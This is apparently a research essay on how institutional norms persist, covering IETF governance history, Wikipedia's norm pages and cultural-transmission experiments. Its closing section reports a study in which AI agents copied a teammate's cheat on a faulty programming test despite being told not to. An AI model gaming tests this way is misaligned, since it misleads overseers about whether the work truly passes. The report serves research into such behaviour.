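The design has also lasted, with a single root and each level delegating to the one below. But most of the categories Postel described have lost their meaning. He reserved .net for the computers of network providers, and it now has 12.5 million names and anyone can buy one. The old restrictions survive mainly in .edu, .gov and .mil. Registries can also no longer leave trademark disputes to the parties.

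For users, access has lasted better than the ban on ownership. The first person to ask for an unused .com name can register it without proving that they run a company. They can lose it to a trademark owner if they registered it in bad faith, and they must pay an annual fee to the registry. The US government tried to persuade the registry to lower its price and failed.

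## The IETF's written rules and working culture

Postel's authority over the root depended on people trusting him personally. The engineers who designed the internet's protocols also relied on trust and habit at first, but after a dispute in 1992 they turned many of their habits into written rules for the IETF.

### Notes that anyone could write

The Network Working Group, an informal group of graduate students, developed the ARPANET's first protocol for communication between computers. Steve Crocker's *Documentation Conventions*, the third RFC, explained in April 1969 how the group should record its work. A note could contain any thought about the network, including a question without an answer, and could be as short as one sentence. Crocker asked for so little because people tend to treat anything in writing as authoritative and hesitate to publish unpolished work. Bucknall and colleagues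 quote his later summary of the ground rules, "that anyone could say anything and that nothing was official".

In the nearly 750 RFCs that Braman read, the authors valued consensus highly but expected to abandon it when experience went against it. They had plenty of experience to draw on because the network often failed. In a 1972 survey, no respondent reported an average of more than two hours between failures, and the network ran without trouble only 35% of the time.

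Braman also found that friendliness had a practical purpose. The designers thought a site's programmers would be less likely to follow the protocols if they saw the network as an intruder. When argument failed, a demonstration might persuade colleagues. In 1970 one designer deliberately flooded the network to show them a fault he had foreseen three years earlier.

The RFCs later became more formal, with stricter categories and more control over what was published. Braman blames this for a sharp decline in discussion of social issues after the first couple of decades. But the documents in the study end in 1979, so they can't show that decline. The events of 1992 are a better test of whether the early habits lasted, because the internet's leaders broke them and everyone else had to decide whether to defend them.

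### The Kobe dispute

By 1991, engineers feared that IP addresses would run out and that routers would have too many routes to track. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which included founders such as Postel, had the final say on standards. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which managed the IETF's working groups, wanted six more months to compare the options.

The IAB met in Kobe, Japan, on 18 and 19 June 1992 and decided that the next version of IP should be based on CLNP, the OSI suite's packet protocol, which had 160-bit addresses. Lyman Chapin, the board's chair, announced the decision on 1 July in *IAB's proposals in response to the work of the ROAD group* (1992), insisting that it didn't mean "adopting OSI". He admitted that the decision offended the internet's traditions. He acknowledged that the IETF normally let many proposals compete until experience favoured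 one, but he thought the internet might "drown in its own explosive success" before that happened.

Protests began the next day. Craig Partridge (1992) warned in *IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake* that engineers would need the approval of ISO, OSI's parent body, to change the internet's most basic protocol. CLNP also lacked multicast, a way of sending one stream to many receivers, which already worked on IP. Steve Deering (1992) of Xerox replied to Partridge that the process was "undemocratic and closed". The IAB had relied on a closed committee, which Deering had joined only after learning of it by accident.

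According to Steve Crocker's *The Process for Organization of Internet Standards Working Group (POISED)* (1994), IAB members later said they had meant to offer advice and open up the discussion. Crocker blamed the misunderstanding partly on growth, which had put two or three layers of management between the board and the working groups. But Chapin's announcement reads more like a decision. In it, he invited a lively discussion but explained that the board had deliberately recommended no alternatives, so that everyone would work towards the same goal.

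Two weeks later the IETF met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a record attendance of 687 (*Proceedings of the Twenty-Fourth Internet Engineering Task Force*, 1992). On 16 July David Clark, a former IAB member, gave a talk about the internet's future called *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Clark, 1992), with the alternative title "Apocalypse Now". In his slides, Clark described an open process as one that lets all voices be heard and a closed process as one that makes progress. He rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Clark also spent much of the talk on security and the strains on the network's design, but Russell (2004) remarked that people remember the slogan because it is catchy.

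The meeting reopened the choice of protocol. In the mailing-list thread *IP version 7*, Brian Carpenter recalls that a proposal by Deering later merged with others and became IPv6.

Participants still disagree about the revolt. Dave Crocker, the email pioneer, had co-written one of the rival proposals, yet he writes in *OSI* (2013) that CLNP had been doing quite well on technical merit. He objected that the IAB "prematurely terminated the community debate". Another participant told Crocker that the IAB had made a mistake but that the community had overreacted. Since even a competitor thought CLNP was doing well, the way the board chose it probably did as much damage as the protocol's faults.

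### From revolt to written procedure

In August Vint Cerf, then president of the Internet Society, asked the IETF to form a working group on its procedures. Steve Crocker, who chaired it, estimated that members sent 20 megabytes of messages, many of them about narrow points. He and Carl Malamud then proposed replacing both boards. At the November meeting, the IAB's leaders prevented this by giving the final power to approve standards to the IESG, which was closer to the working groups.

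The group still had to decide who would choose the boards' members. An election would have required a list of voters, but the IETF had no formal membership and no tradition of voting, so the group gave the job to a committee of volunteers, drawn by lot if too many came forward. The Internet Society's trustees approved the plan in December. The first committee had its nominees ready for the meeting in Columbus, Ohio, the following spring, although snowstorms delayed some of its work, according to an IETF report.

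The IETF's decision not to vote looks like path dependence. Participants considered voting but rejected it because the IETF already let people take part without becoming members, which made voting impractical. The informal notes of 1969 look more like imprinting, since the students worked informally from the start.

The Kobe dispute also shows that a norm can persist after its creators lose control of it. Several of the people who lost power in 1992 had helped create the traditions that the IETF defended against them. Dave Crocker thinks that only personal respect kept the community from disbanding the IAB.

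### How chairs judge consensus

Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains why the chair of a working group can't judge rough consensus by counting supporters. The group has to address an objection, but it doesn't have to satisfy the person who raised it. Suppose 100 people favour a design and five say it will fail on slow connections. If nobody can answer them, the chair shouldn't declare consensus. If others test the design on slow connections and it works, the chair can declare consensus even if the five still dislike it.

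At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal. Humming gives chairs a rough sense of opinion without producing a count that people might treat as a vote. Resnick recommends using a hum to find objections, so it should usually come before a discussion, not replace it. Chairs confirm decisions on the group's mailing list so that people who missed the meeting can object. Anyone who thinks a chair has misjudged consensus can appeal, ultimately to the IESG and the IAB.

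This gives chairs a lot of discretion. In 2025, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein accused the chairs of the web encryption group of declaring consensus despite unresolved objections. Experienced participants also disagree about what "rough consensus" means. Dave Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, translates it as "strongly dominant agreement", which is closer to a large majority than to Resnick's test. Crocker praises Resnick's account of how the IETF treats minority concerns, but says it seems far less applicable now.

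### A committee drawn by lot

The nominating committee, or NomCom, still appoints the IETF's leaders, including the members of the IESG and the IAB. The organisers draw its voting members at random from volunteers for one-year terms, using a published method that anyone can repeat to check the result. Another body must confirm the committee's choices. The IAB confirms those for the IESG, and the Internet Society's board confirms those for the IAB.

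Participants can also remove a leader before their term ends. If enough of them sign a petition, the organisers draw a separate recall committee by the same random method, and its members vote on whether to remove the leader. The table compares the plan that Steve Crocker reported with the current rules, as described by Bucknall and colleagues.

| | 1992 plan | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members of the nominating committee | 7 | 10 |
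| Usual qualification | Attended two meetings | Attended three of the last five meetings |
| What starts a recall | A complaint that an ombudsman can't resolve | A petition by 20 qualified participants |
| Vote needed to remove a leader | Two thirds | Three quarters |

Choosing the committee's members at random makes it hard for any one group to control. If 100 people volunteered under the 1992 plan and 20 of them worked for one company, that company would get a majority of the seven seats in only about 3% of draws. The current rules also allow no more than two voting members from the same employer.

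The draw doesn't remove bias from the committee's own choices. A group of women in the IETF once put forward many female candidates for leadership positions, and none got a post, according to Motherboard's *Memo Decries American White Male Culture at Internet Engineering Task Force*. Narelle Clark, a co-author of the memo, called this "a pretty clear case of systemic bias". Another participant, Kathleen Moriarty, thought bias might explain some of the decisions but warned against explaining all of them that way. It's hard to judge between them without knowing how the women's experience compared with the chosen men's.

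### How open was the early work?

Russell partly blames OSI's failure on its openness, and he also thinks early internet work was less open than its reputation suggests. His chapter *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* appeared in a 2014 book on the history of open standards. According to the engineer Andrew Sullivan's summary of the book, the internet's designers could move faster than OSI's committees because they had to satisfy only one customer, the US Defense Department. The government was still supporting internet work in 1992, when DARPA, the National Science Foundation and two other US agencies jointly sponsored the meeting at which Clark gave his speech rejecting kings.

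Dave Crocker replies that central funding didn't mean decisions were made centrally. He concedes that the funders sometimes intervened at important moments, but says designers usually had to win the agreement of very independent people. Anyone could read the internet's specifications for free, while OSI charged for its documents. Crocker once met someone in northern Borneo who had read the RFCs. Another participant, Karl, recalls in *The Great Debate* that his small company considered joining the OSI committees but found the fees suited companies the size of IBM.

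These replies show that OSI was in some ways less open than its reputation suggests, but they don't refute Russell. He writes about whose approval the designers needed, while Crocker and Karl mostly discuss who could read the documents or afford to join. Early internet work was easier to read about than to join. The IETF was invitation-only at first, as Partridge recalls in *This Review is for Everyone*, and Crocker dates complete openness to around 1987. By then TCP/IP, SMTP and the DNS were all in use. Russell is therefore largely right about the period when the founders made their most lasting technical choices. The norm of open participation was only about five years old when the IETF defended it in 1992.

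### Confrontation and the belief that protocols don't prescribe

Open meetings don't guarantee newcomers any influence. Corinne Cath, who also publishes as Cath-Speth, did three years of fieldwork and 65 interviews for the thesis *Changing Minds and Machines* (2021). She studied human rights advocates who began working with IETF engineers in 2014. The advocates wanted designers to consider how protocols affect rights such as freedom of expression, and in October 2017 they published guidance for doing so.

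Engineers rarely used the guidance. In *The Technology We Choose to Create*, Cath found only a few later RFCs with a section on human rights, one of which compared its security protocol to the right to bear arms.

Cath attributes this resistance to what she calls "protocol non-prescriptiveness", the belief that engineers shouldn't tell people how to use their technology. Many of the engineers she interviewed saw standards as voluntary advice for making networks work together. Unlike the advocates, who talked about connecting people, engineers often talked about connecting machines. Some engineers also feared that human rights requirements would turn the IETF into a central authority and make it more like an intergovernmental body.

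The way IETF participants treated each other also created an obstacle. In an essay for HackCurio, Cath describes the IETF's reputation for running on "loud men talking loudly". In a 2021 presentation, she argues that participants confuse open procedures with an accessible culture. One woman told her that women already get plenty of this treatment in their personal lives and that she didn't need it at work.

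Cath helped write the guidance whose reception she studied, which gave her unusual access but also a stake in explaining why it failed. The scholars Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei offer an explanation less flattering to the advocates, who they say overestimated how much protocols determine what happens in society. The interviews show that many engineers believed protocols shouldn't prescribe behaviour, but can't show how much this belief contributed to the rejection. An engineer who thought the guidance was useless could have cited the same principle.

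### Surveillance, end users and conduct

IETF engineers don't always refuse to take sides on how people use networks. In May 2014, a year after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of US and British surveillance, the IETF published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258), which committed it to designing protocols that make mass surveillance harder where possible. The RFC uses "attack" in a technical sense that doesn't depend on who is watching or why, which allowed engineers to treat a political issue as a security problem. Cath quotes one participant who said that some people thought the document went too far and others not nearly far enough, "so it's probably about right".

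The IETF acted on this policy when it revised the web's main encryption protocol. Some companies asked for a way to keep decrypting traffic inside their own data centres, but the working group didn't adopt their proposals. In 2018 the European standards body ETSI published a variant that allowed it, which the IETF couldn't stop companies from using.

Cath's thesis explains this selectivity as "engineered innocence", meaning that engineers mostly intervene in public-interest questions when someone threatens the liberty and autonomy they value themselves. The decision on surveillance fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that surveillance exploited specific weaknesses engineers knew how to fix, while following the human rights guidance meant considering a much wider range of possible harms. A better test would be whether engineers act to protect a right they don't usually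 champion when an equally specific technical change could protect it.

Nottingham's *The Internet is for End Users* (RFC 8890), published by the IAB in August 2020, argues that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of others, such as network operators. This is hard to reconcile with the view that protocols serve machines. But the IAB lost its final say over standards after Kobe, so the RFC is advice to the working groups. It is better evidence of what the board believed than of what most engineers believed.

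That same month, the IETF chair muted a mailing-list discussion about whether to stop using terms such as "master" and "slave" in technical documents. Several human rights advocates and industry engineers had raised concerns about the terms, and Cath reports that the tone of the replies often breached the code of conduct. The chair wasn't sure whether anyone had muted a discussion on the IETF's main list before.

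The IETF has written rules for dealing with people who disrupt its work. Since 2004 the IESG has been able to revoke a person's right to post after consulting the community, and in 2016 the IETF adopted a procedure for handling harassment. By 2025 a working group was drafting a common approach to moderation. Moderation limits Crocker's original rule that anyone could say anything, but it may also retain participants who would otherwise leave. Researchers could test this by comparing the number of newcomers who post again on a list before its moderation becomes stricter with the number who do so afterward.

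### What lasted in words, rules and practice

Clark's slogan has lasted better than the doubts about openness and speed that accompanied it. Engineers still describe the IETF as open to anyone with an email address.

The written rules have preserved the IETF's lack of formal membership, its free documents, and its use of rough consensus. The random draw has survived for more than thirty years, though its numbers have changed. The idea that "nothing was official" has not survived, because some RFCs are now the internet's official standards. The IAB never regained the authority it lost after Kobe.

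The IETF's working practice has changed more than its written rules. Dave Crocker remembers that early designers wanted something working as soon as possible, while OSI's committees measured progress in years. He says that most internet work now takes years too. Anyone can still join a working group without paying or asking permission, but it's much easier to stay until the end if an employer pays for the time.

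## Who holds influence in the IETF as participants change

Anyone may join an IETF working group, so newcomers could displace the people with influence every few years. The IETF's public archives show who wrote each email and draft, and usually who employed them, so researchers can check whether this happens. The archives don't show what those people valued. Most of the studies start in 2000 or later, long after the founders had finished TCP/IP, SMTP and the DNS, and none continues past April 2021. They can show whether later participants kept their influence, but not whether the founders passed on their values.

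### The best-connected tenth

In *The Web We Weave*, Khare, Karan and colleagues analysed 2.1 million emails sent to IETF mailing lists from 2000 to 2019. They linked two people whenever one replied to the other, then ranked everyone by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of replies between two others.

Suppose Ana and Ben discuss routing with each other, Dev and Eve discuss security with each other, and Cleo exchanges replies with all four. The shortest chain from Ana or Ben to Dev or Eve always runs through Cleo. There are four such pairs, so Cleo scores 4 and everyone else scores 0. If Cleo leaves, the network splits in two. But if Ben and Dev start replying to each other, Cleo's score falls to 2, and the other four would stay connected if Cleo left.

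The top tenth of participants by this measure sent 43.75% of the emails on average, and they typically stayed there for at least six or seven years. As the years went on, newcomers to that group had spent longer in the IETF before reaching it.

The method probably exaggerates both trends. Each yearly network includes replies from the previous five years, so one very busy year can keep someone near the top for several more. Because the emails start in 2000, an engineer who joined in 1990 could look like a newcomer in 2001, which would make the early waits seem shorter than they were.

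The network also came to depend less on its core. In 2000–2004, removing the top 5% of participants cut the largest connected group by more than half. By 2015–2019, it took removing the top 15% to have the same effect. Influential participants kept their influence, but more of the others were in direct contact with one another.

A participant whose objections provoke hundreds of replies would get a high score even if nobody followed their advice. Khare and colleagues therefore looked at which drafts working groups adopted, which was 17% of 11,632. Groups were more likely to adopt a draft if one of its authors was highly central, or worked for Cisco or AT&T. But the predictions were fairly weak. Given one adopted draft and one rejected draft, a model using the authors' activity, connections and employers would rank the adopted one higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.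 Experienced authors may also just write better drafts, or know what a group wants.

### Chairs and everyone else

Most working group chairs were prominent before they got the job. Khare and colleagues found that 87.5% of new chairs had been in the top fifth of mailing-list participants the year before.

*Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (Barnes, Karan and colleagues, 2023) compared chairs with ordinary participants and with area directors, who each help oversee many working groups. Between 2012 and 2021, chairs rose from 6% to 10% of active participants, and their share of the conversation rose from 25% to 35%.

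The average chair became slightly less dominant, even though these figures seem to show chairs taking over. Chairs' share of the conversation was about 4.2 times their share of participants at the start and 3.5 times at the end. The number of chairs hardly changed, so they became a larger share of participants mainly because fewer other people were active. There were about 15 ordinary participants per chair in 2013 and 8 in 2021.

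Ordinary participants replied to chairs more often than chairs replied to them. Barnes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chairs encourage others to speak up, but they didn't analyse what the emails said. Chairs also started between 30% and 50% of all discussions, which brought them replies. People may also write to chairs because chairs decide whether a group has reached rough consensus.

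Becoming a chair or area director made only a modest difference to how many emails people sent. New chairs averaged 67 in the year before they took the role and 77 in the year after, while new area directors averaged 219 before and 209 after. The IETF seems to give these positions to people who are already very active, which helps explain why the same group keeps its influence without any rule that favours it.

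### From research laboratories to equipment makers

Weyrauch and Winzen's *Internet fragmentation, political structuring, and organizational concentration in transnational engineering networks* also covers the founders' period, because its data on RFC authors run from 1969 to 2018. In the early years, many authors came from BBN, the University of Southern California and UCLA. Companies arrived in large numbers after 1991, as the web spread and restrictions on commercial traffic ended. Cisco, which makes network equipment, became the leading source of authors until its Chinese competitor Huawei overtook it in 2018.

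The founders' institutions therefore lost their lead. Cisco, founded in 1984, kept a strong position for much longer, and Weyrauch and Winzen suggest that it benefited from joining before most of its competitors. Joining early in the commercial period seems to have brought more lasting influence than joining at the very beginning.

Authorship also became more concentrated. Weyrauch and Winzen found that the six most active companies supplied about a quarter of authors in the early 1990s and over 40% by 2018. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found a similar trend but lower shares. In its data, the ten largest employers had 25.6% of authors in 2001 and 35.4% in 2020, and Cisco had more authors than Huawei every year.

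The two sets of figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing. McQuistin and colleagues counted each author once a year for each employer, however many RFCs that person wrote, and knew the employers of only about 80% of authors. Giving prolific authors more weight could produce a higher share for the big companies. The exact level of concentration is therefore uncertain, but concentration clearly rose.

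About 30% of each year's authors had never written an RFC before. They often had experienced co-authors, since most RFCs had at least one author who had been active for more than ten years. Working together gives veterans a chance to pass on their habits, although author lists don't record whether they do.

Researchers can't infer an engineer's values from their employer. Someone at Cisco in 2020 might have cared about open standards as much as someone at BBN in 1975, or might have defended them because Cisco sold equipment that used them. Researchers could learn more by checking whether long-standing participants were more willing than newcomers to support an open design when the design would have hurt their employer.

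### Why the same countries keep sending people

McQuistin and colleagues found that 75% of RFC authors with known locations were in North America in 2001. By 2020 this had fallen to 44%, while Europe's share had risen from 17% to 40% and Asia's from 6% to 14%. Africa and South America each had only about 0.5%.

Meeting attendance seems to show a different trend. Winzen and Weyrauch found in *Leaders and participation in transnational internet governance* that the US lead grew between 2008 and 2017. However, they counted people under the country of their employer's headquarters, so an engineer at Google's Tokyo office counted as American. McQuistin and colleagues used the location that authors gave. Much of the apparent conflict would disappear if IETF participants had spread around the world faster than their employers' headquarters.

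Winzen and Weyrauch also found that the number of people a country sent to the July 2008 meeting explained about 90% of the variation in attendance at the next 26 meetings. They attribute part of this stability to path dependence, in which leaders tell acquaintances about the IETF and how to be effective there, and some of those people later become leaders. For example, Mike St. Johns, whose boss was the IETF's first chair, went to the first meeting in 1986 and ended up helping to run the programme.

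Countries with at least five working group chairs tended to send 15 to 20 more people to each meeting, even after Winzen and Weyrauch controlled for factors such as technology exports and population. But a stable ranking of countries isn't enough to show path dependence. A country with a large technology industry would probably send many engineers every year, whoever had attended the first meeting. The link between chairs and attendance also became weaker and less consistent when Winzen and Weyrauch controlled for lasting differences between countries, and they don't claim strong evidence of cause and effect. A better test would be whether a country's attendance falls after one of its chairs moves abroad for unrelated reasons.

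### Did commercial interests slow the IETF down?

As companies joined, they had more to gain or lose from each standard. *Standard Setting Committees*, a draft paper by Simcoe (2010), modelled how this could delay agreement.

Each member of a committee has a design and tries to improve it in every round. The member with the best design then asks the others to accept it and can offer concessions, such as a technical compromise or cheap patent licences. If anyone refuses, the committee holds another round. Waiting may be worthwhile because the designs improve, but it takes time and money.

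Suppose two companies must choose between their designs. Agreeing now is worth 14 to the company whose design wins and 10 to the other. Waiting is worth 11 to each, so agreeing now gives them more in total, 24 rather than 22. The losing company will accept only if it receives a concession worth at least 1. If the winner can provide this by giving up 1, it keeps 13 and they agree. But if only a quarter of what the winner gives up benefits the loser, the winner must give up 4. That leaves it with 10, less than the 11 it would get by waiting, so it prefers to wait.

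In Simcoe's model, committees take longer than they should only when members have a private stake in winning and concessions are inefficient. Without private stakes, members have no reason to hold out for their own design, and if concessions are perfectly efficient, they can compensate the loser.

To test this, Simcoe used IETF drafts first submitted between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on each working group's mailing list with a .com or .net address, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial groups might be slow for other reasons, such as harder technical problems, so he compared standards with informational and experimental RFCs. These go through the same review, often in the same group, but companies have much less reason to fight over them because they don't receive the IETF's endorsement.

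Standards took about 4.5 days longer with each additional percentage point of private-sector participation, while other RFCs took 3.3 days less, a difference of 7.8 days. Since participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, Simcoe estimated that commercialisation had added nearly eight months to a typical standard. The estimate depends considerably on the method.

| Method | Days per percentage point | Effect of a 30-point rise |
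|---|---|---|
| Standards compared with other RFCs | 7.8 | 234 days |
| The same, using only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 days |
| The same, comparing documents within each working group | 5.4 | 162 days |
| Adjusted for drafts that may have changed category during review | 12.3 | 369 days |
| Standards alone | 4.2 | 126 days |

The version published in the American Economic Review (Simcoe 2012) still linked the slowdown to commercialisation. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing because it holds under every method. The eight-month estimate is less certain, since nearly half of the 7.8-day difference comes from other RFCs getting faster. It is right only if standards would have sped up as the other RFCs did had companies not fought over them.

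Engineers might take longer over a standard than an informational document even if nobody were trying to win, because a standard that many companies will build into their products deserves a more careful review. Simcoe accepts that some delay can improve the result and doesn't claim that faster standards would have left users better off.

Commercial conflict also cannot explain most of the slowdown. Over the period, the time needed for a standard grew by 49 days a year, while the time for other RFCs, which have little commercial importance, grew by 31 days a year.

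The IETF kept slowing down after the period Simcoe studied. McQuistin and colleagues found that the median time from first draft to RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Companies already made up over 80% of participants by 2001, so at the rate Simcoe estimated, even a rise to 100% would add only about 156 of the 701 extra days. That rate may have grown, as Simcoe found signs that commercial conflict was causing longer delays over time. The typical page count stayed about the same, so longer documents don't explain the slowdown. McQuistin and colleagues suggest that authors now have to discuss their work with more people. The share of authors who exchanged emails with more than 25 others in a year rose from 5.5% in 2000 to almost a quarter in 2015.

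Simcoe found that commercial participation was most strongly linked to delays in setting standards for applications and for transport, the level at which TCP works. The link was much weaker for routing standards. Companies were developing new products mostly at the higher levels, and the founders had settled basic protocols such as IP before many companies had a reason to fight over them. Simcoe suggests that the internet's success as a base for new inventions is partly due to this timing.

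## How newcomers adopt existing norms in Wikipedia and in experiments

The IETF's archives can't show whether newcomers take on the values of the veterans they work with. Wikipedia has kept a record of its rules since its first year, so it is easier to see which ones lasted. In experiments, researchers can also introduce a norm, replace everyone who knew where it came from, and see how much of the norm remains.

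A norm can outlive its founders because they rarely all leave at once. Newcomers learn it from the members who remain, then teach it to others who never met the founders. How long the norm lasts depends on how much of it survives each handover, and a fairly small improvement in copying can make a short-lived habit look permanent. If each newcomer picks up 80% of the previous person's habit, about a third is left after five handovers and about a tenth after ten. At 99%, about 90% is left after ten.

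### Wikipedia's earliest rules

Wikipedia's volunteer editors write down their norms on pages separate from the encyclopedia's articles. In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016) found 1,976 of these pages in the English edition by following links from one of them, "Assume good faith". Only 169 were policies or guidelines. Most of the others were essays giving editors' advice or opinions.

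A page's influence was measured by its centrality, which is how often a reader would land on it by clicking links at random and, 15% of the time, jumping to a random page instead. A link from a central page therefore counts for more than one from an obscure essay. Centrality was only moderately correlated with how often people viewed a page (0.32), but more strongly with how many people had edited it (0.72).

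The twenty most central pages in 2015 all existed by the end of 2006. Eleven of them dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3% of the active editors it would have at its peak in March 2007. The most central page, which tells editors to write from a neutral point of view, dates from December 2001. Pages' centrality in 2001 correlated at 0.87 with their centrality in 2015. Editors kept adding essays, but the structure of the network was largely stable by 2008.

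New pages had trouble catching up because pages gained links roughly in proportion to the number they already had. At the average rates Heaberlin and DeDeo found, a page with 50 links would gain about six a year, while a page with five would gain about one every two years. The Pólya urn model works in much the same way.

The study probably overstates the norms' stability somewhat. It includes only pages that still existed in August 2015, so it misses any early rules that editors had deleted by then. Editors can also rewrite a page without changing its title, so the results show that the same topics remained central, but not that editors in 2015 were following the same rules as editors in 2001.

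### Were the leading pages early or just general?

The leading pages may have become central because they came first, or because their principles are so general that narrower pages have to refer to them. For example, one essay warns editors about propaganda and links to the neutrality page to explain what "undue weight" means.

Many of the oldest pages are no more central than the newest ones, so being created early clearly wasn't enough to make a page central. Heaberlin and DeDeo also found that a page's age didn't predict its centrality after they controlled for other factors, such as how many people had edited it. This second result is weaker evidence against an early advantage than it seems, because an early start may be why a page attracted so many editors.

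General rules probably had an advantage, but only if editors wrote them before the structure settled. Some pages ranked high without stating a general principle, such as the one about redirects, which send readers from one title to another. It ranked 15th. A page also didn't have to be among the very first, since "Identifying reliable sources" dates from February 2005 but ranked third, above three of the four pages from 2001 in the top twenty.

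Heaberlin and DeDeo suggest two other explanations. The early rules may have worked well, or people may have joined Wikipedia because they already agreed with them. Other language editions could help separate these possibilities, because their editors can set their own norms. If neutrality became central even in editions that adopted it late, its content would seem to matter more than when it was adopted. The comparison would work only if those editors hadn't just translated the English rules.

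Early rules can also suit the people who wrote them better than those who come later. Heaberlin and DeDeo imagine early editors who are students with flexible hours. These students might write rules on the assumption that everyone can answer criticism quickly, which would put editors with less flexible jobs at a disadvantage in disputes.

### A planted norm in a dark room

Participants in an experiment don't choose a group because they like its norms. In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell used such an experiment to test whether people would pass on an arbitrary norm. They used an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move a few centimetres. Sherif (1937) had explained that viewers have no objective standard for judging the movement, so each settles on their own range.

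*How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (Kashima, 2014) describes one version of the experiment, in which groups of three estimated how far a light had moved. Two members of each group worked for the experimenters and announced much larger distances than people normally report. The real participant began to give similarly large estimates. The experimenters then replaced the planted participants, and later the real ones, one at a time with people who knew nothing about the arrangement.

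Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) report in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that the exaggeration lasted for about four or five generations after the last planted participant left, with each replacement counting as a generation. If the longest-serving member left each time, then after the second replacement the people passing on the norm had never heard a planted participant.

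Estimates eventually returned to the level of groups that nobody had misled. *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, by Baum, Richerson and colleagues, describes the decline as gradual, as one would expect if each newcomer copied most but not all of the exaggeration. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary tradition, so beliefs that last must have some value of their own. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, by Caldwell and Eve (2014), quotes their explanation that there was "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction". Newcomers could look at the light themselves, and they moved the estimates back towards what they saw.

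### Why an office made the norm last longer

In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment with different instructions. She told some participants to think of the group as like an organisation or an office, where people have separate tasks and the work stays the same when someone retires and is replaced. Newcomers in these groups copied the exaggerated estimates more closely.

Zucker's version used the same light as the original experiment, but its instructions gave newcomers a different reason to copy others' estimates. In the original, newcomers heard what a couple of strangers thought they saw and could compare that with their own impression. In Zucker's version, they could take a large estimate as the organisation's way of doing the job and a much smaller one as a mistake. Zucker (1987) later defined an institutional practice as one that people treat as a rule and that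 belongs to a formal structure, not to particular people.

Mesoudi and Whiten give a different explanation, that people copy more readily within a group they feel they belong to. The instructions suggested both belonging and continuity, so it's hard to tell which mattered more. Participants may also have guessed that the experimenter wanted steady answers, but real organisations give new employees similar hints, so the result is still relevant to them. Jacobs and Campbell's conclusion seems too strong, because an arbitrary norm can last longer when it comes with a role.

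### Uncertainty, usefulness and advice

People also copy more when they can't tell whether their own idea would work. Caldwell and Eve asked participants, in chains of five, to build the tallest tower they could from dry spaghetti and modelling clay, and paid them according to its height. Each participant first saw photographs of two earlier towers. The first person in each chain saw towers that the experimenters had built to one of two designs.

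The experimenters told half of the chains of participants that each tower would have to survive structural tests before being measured. There were no tests, but participants in these chains copied more closely. The last three people in each of these chains had never seen the experimenters' towers, but still built towers that looked more like those than like the alternative design. In the other chains, this resemblance had disappeared by then. Participants copied both designs about equally closely, even though one led to shorter towers.

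Protocol engineers have good reason for similar caution, as SCTP's failure outside the laboratory showed.

Useful norms can last even when newcomers can't easily see why they are useful. Baum and colleagues let groups of four choose between red puzzles, which paid each member 10 cents, and blue ones, which paid 25 cents but required a wait. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced one member. When the wait was three minutes, red puzzles paid better overall, and all six groups strongly preferred them by the fourth generation. Existing members told newcomers what to choose, though the reasons they gave weren't always correct.

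Advice may preserve a norm better than example. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 2003 experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which two players earned money only if they chose the same option, but each player had a different option that would earn them more. Successive pairs formed stable conventions when the previous pair gave them advice and reasons, but not when they saw only a history of earlier choices. This result somewhat supports the IETF's habit of explaining its procedures in RFCs.

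### Conventions among AI agents

Researchers can control exactly what an AI agent has seen, which is much harder with people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) randomly paired agents from a group of 24. In each round, both agents in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five rounds, and nobody told them they were part of a group.

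Groups running on each of the four language models settled on a single letter, and groups on three of the models did so by round 15. All the agents stayed in their groups, but within five more rounds they could no longer see how their convention had started. Most of the conventions still held after that.

The researchers then committed some agents to always using a letter other than the group's convention. One committed agent out of 48 was enough to overturn one convention, while overturning another took 16 out of 24. The number needed depended on the model and on the letter. In groups running on one of the models, agents switched from a weaker letter to a stronger one without any committed agents, much as people in the dark room drifted back to smaller estimates.

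Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the expected result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that recognising the game wouldn't tell an agent which letter to choose, since all the letters are equally good. They also point out that if the models were following a script for agreement, a minority shouldn't be able to overturn what they had agreed on. This is a good defence of the results about which letter wins. The models may still have learned from training to repeat whatever worked last time, but a convention can persist for that reason too.

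### Cheating that spreads but may not last

Agents also copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave them programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions told them not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record.

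Those figures are for one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

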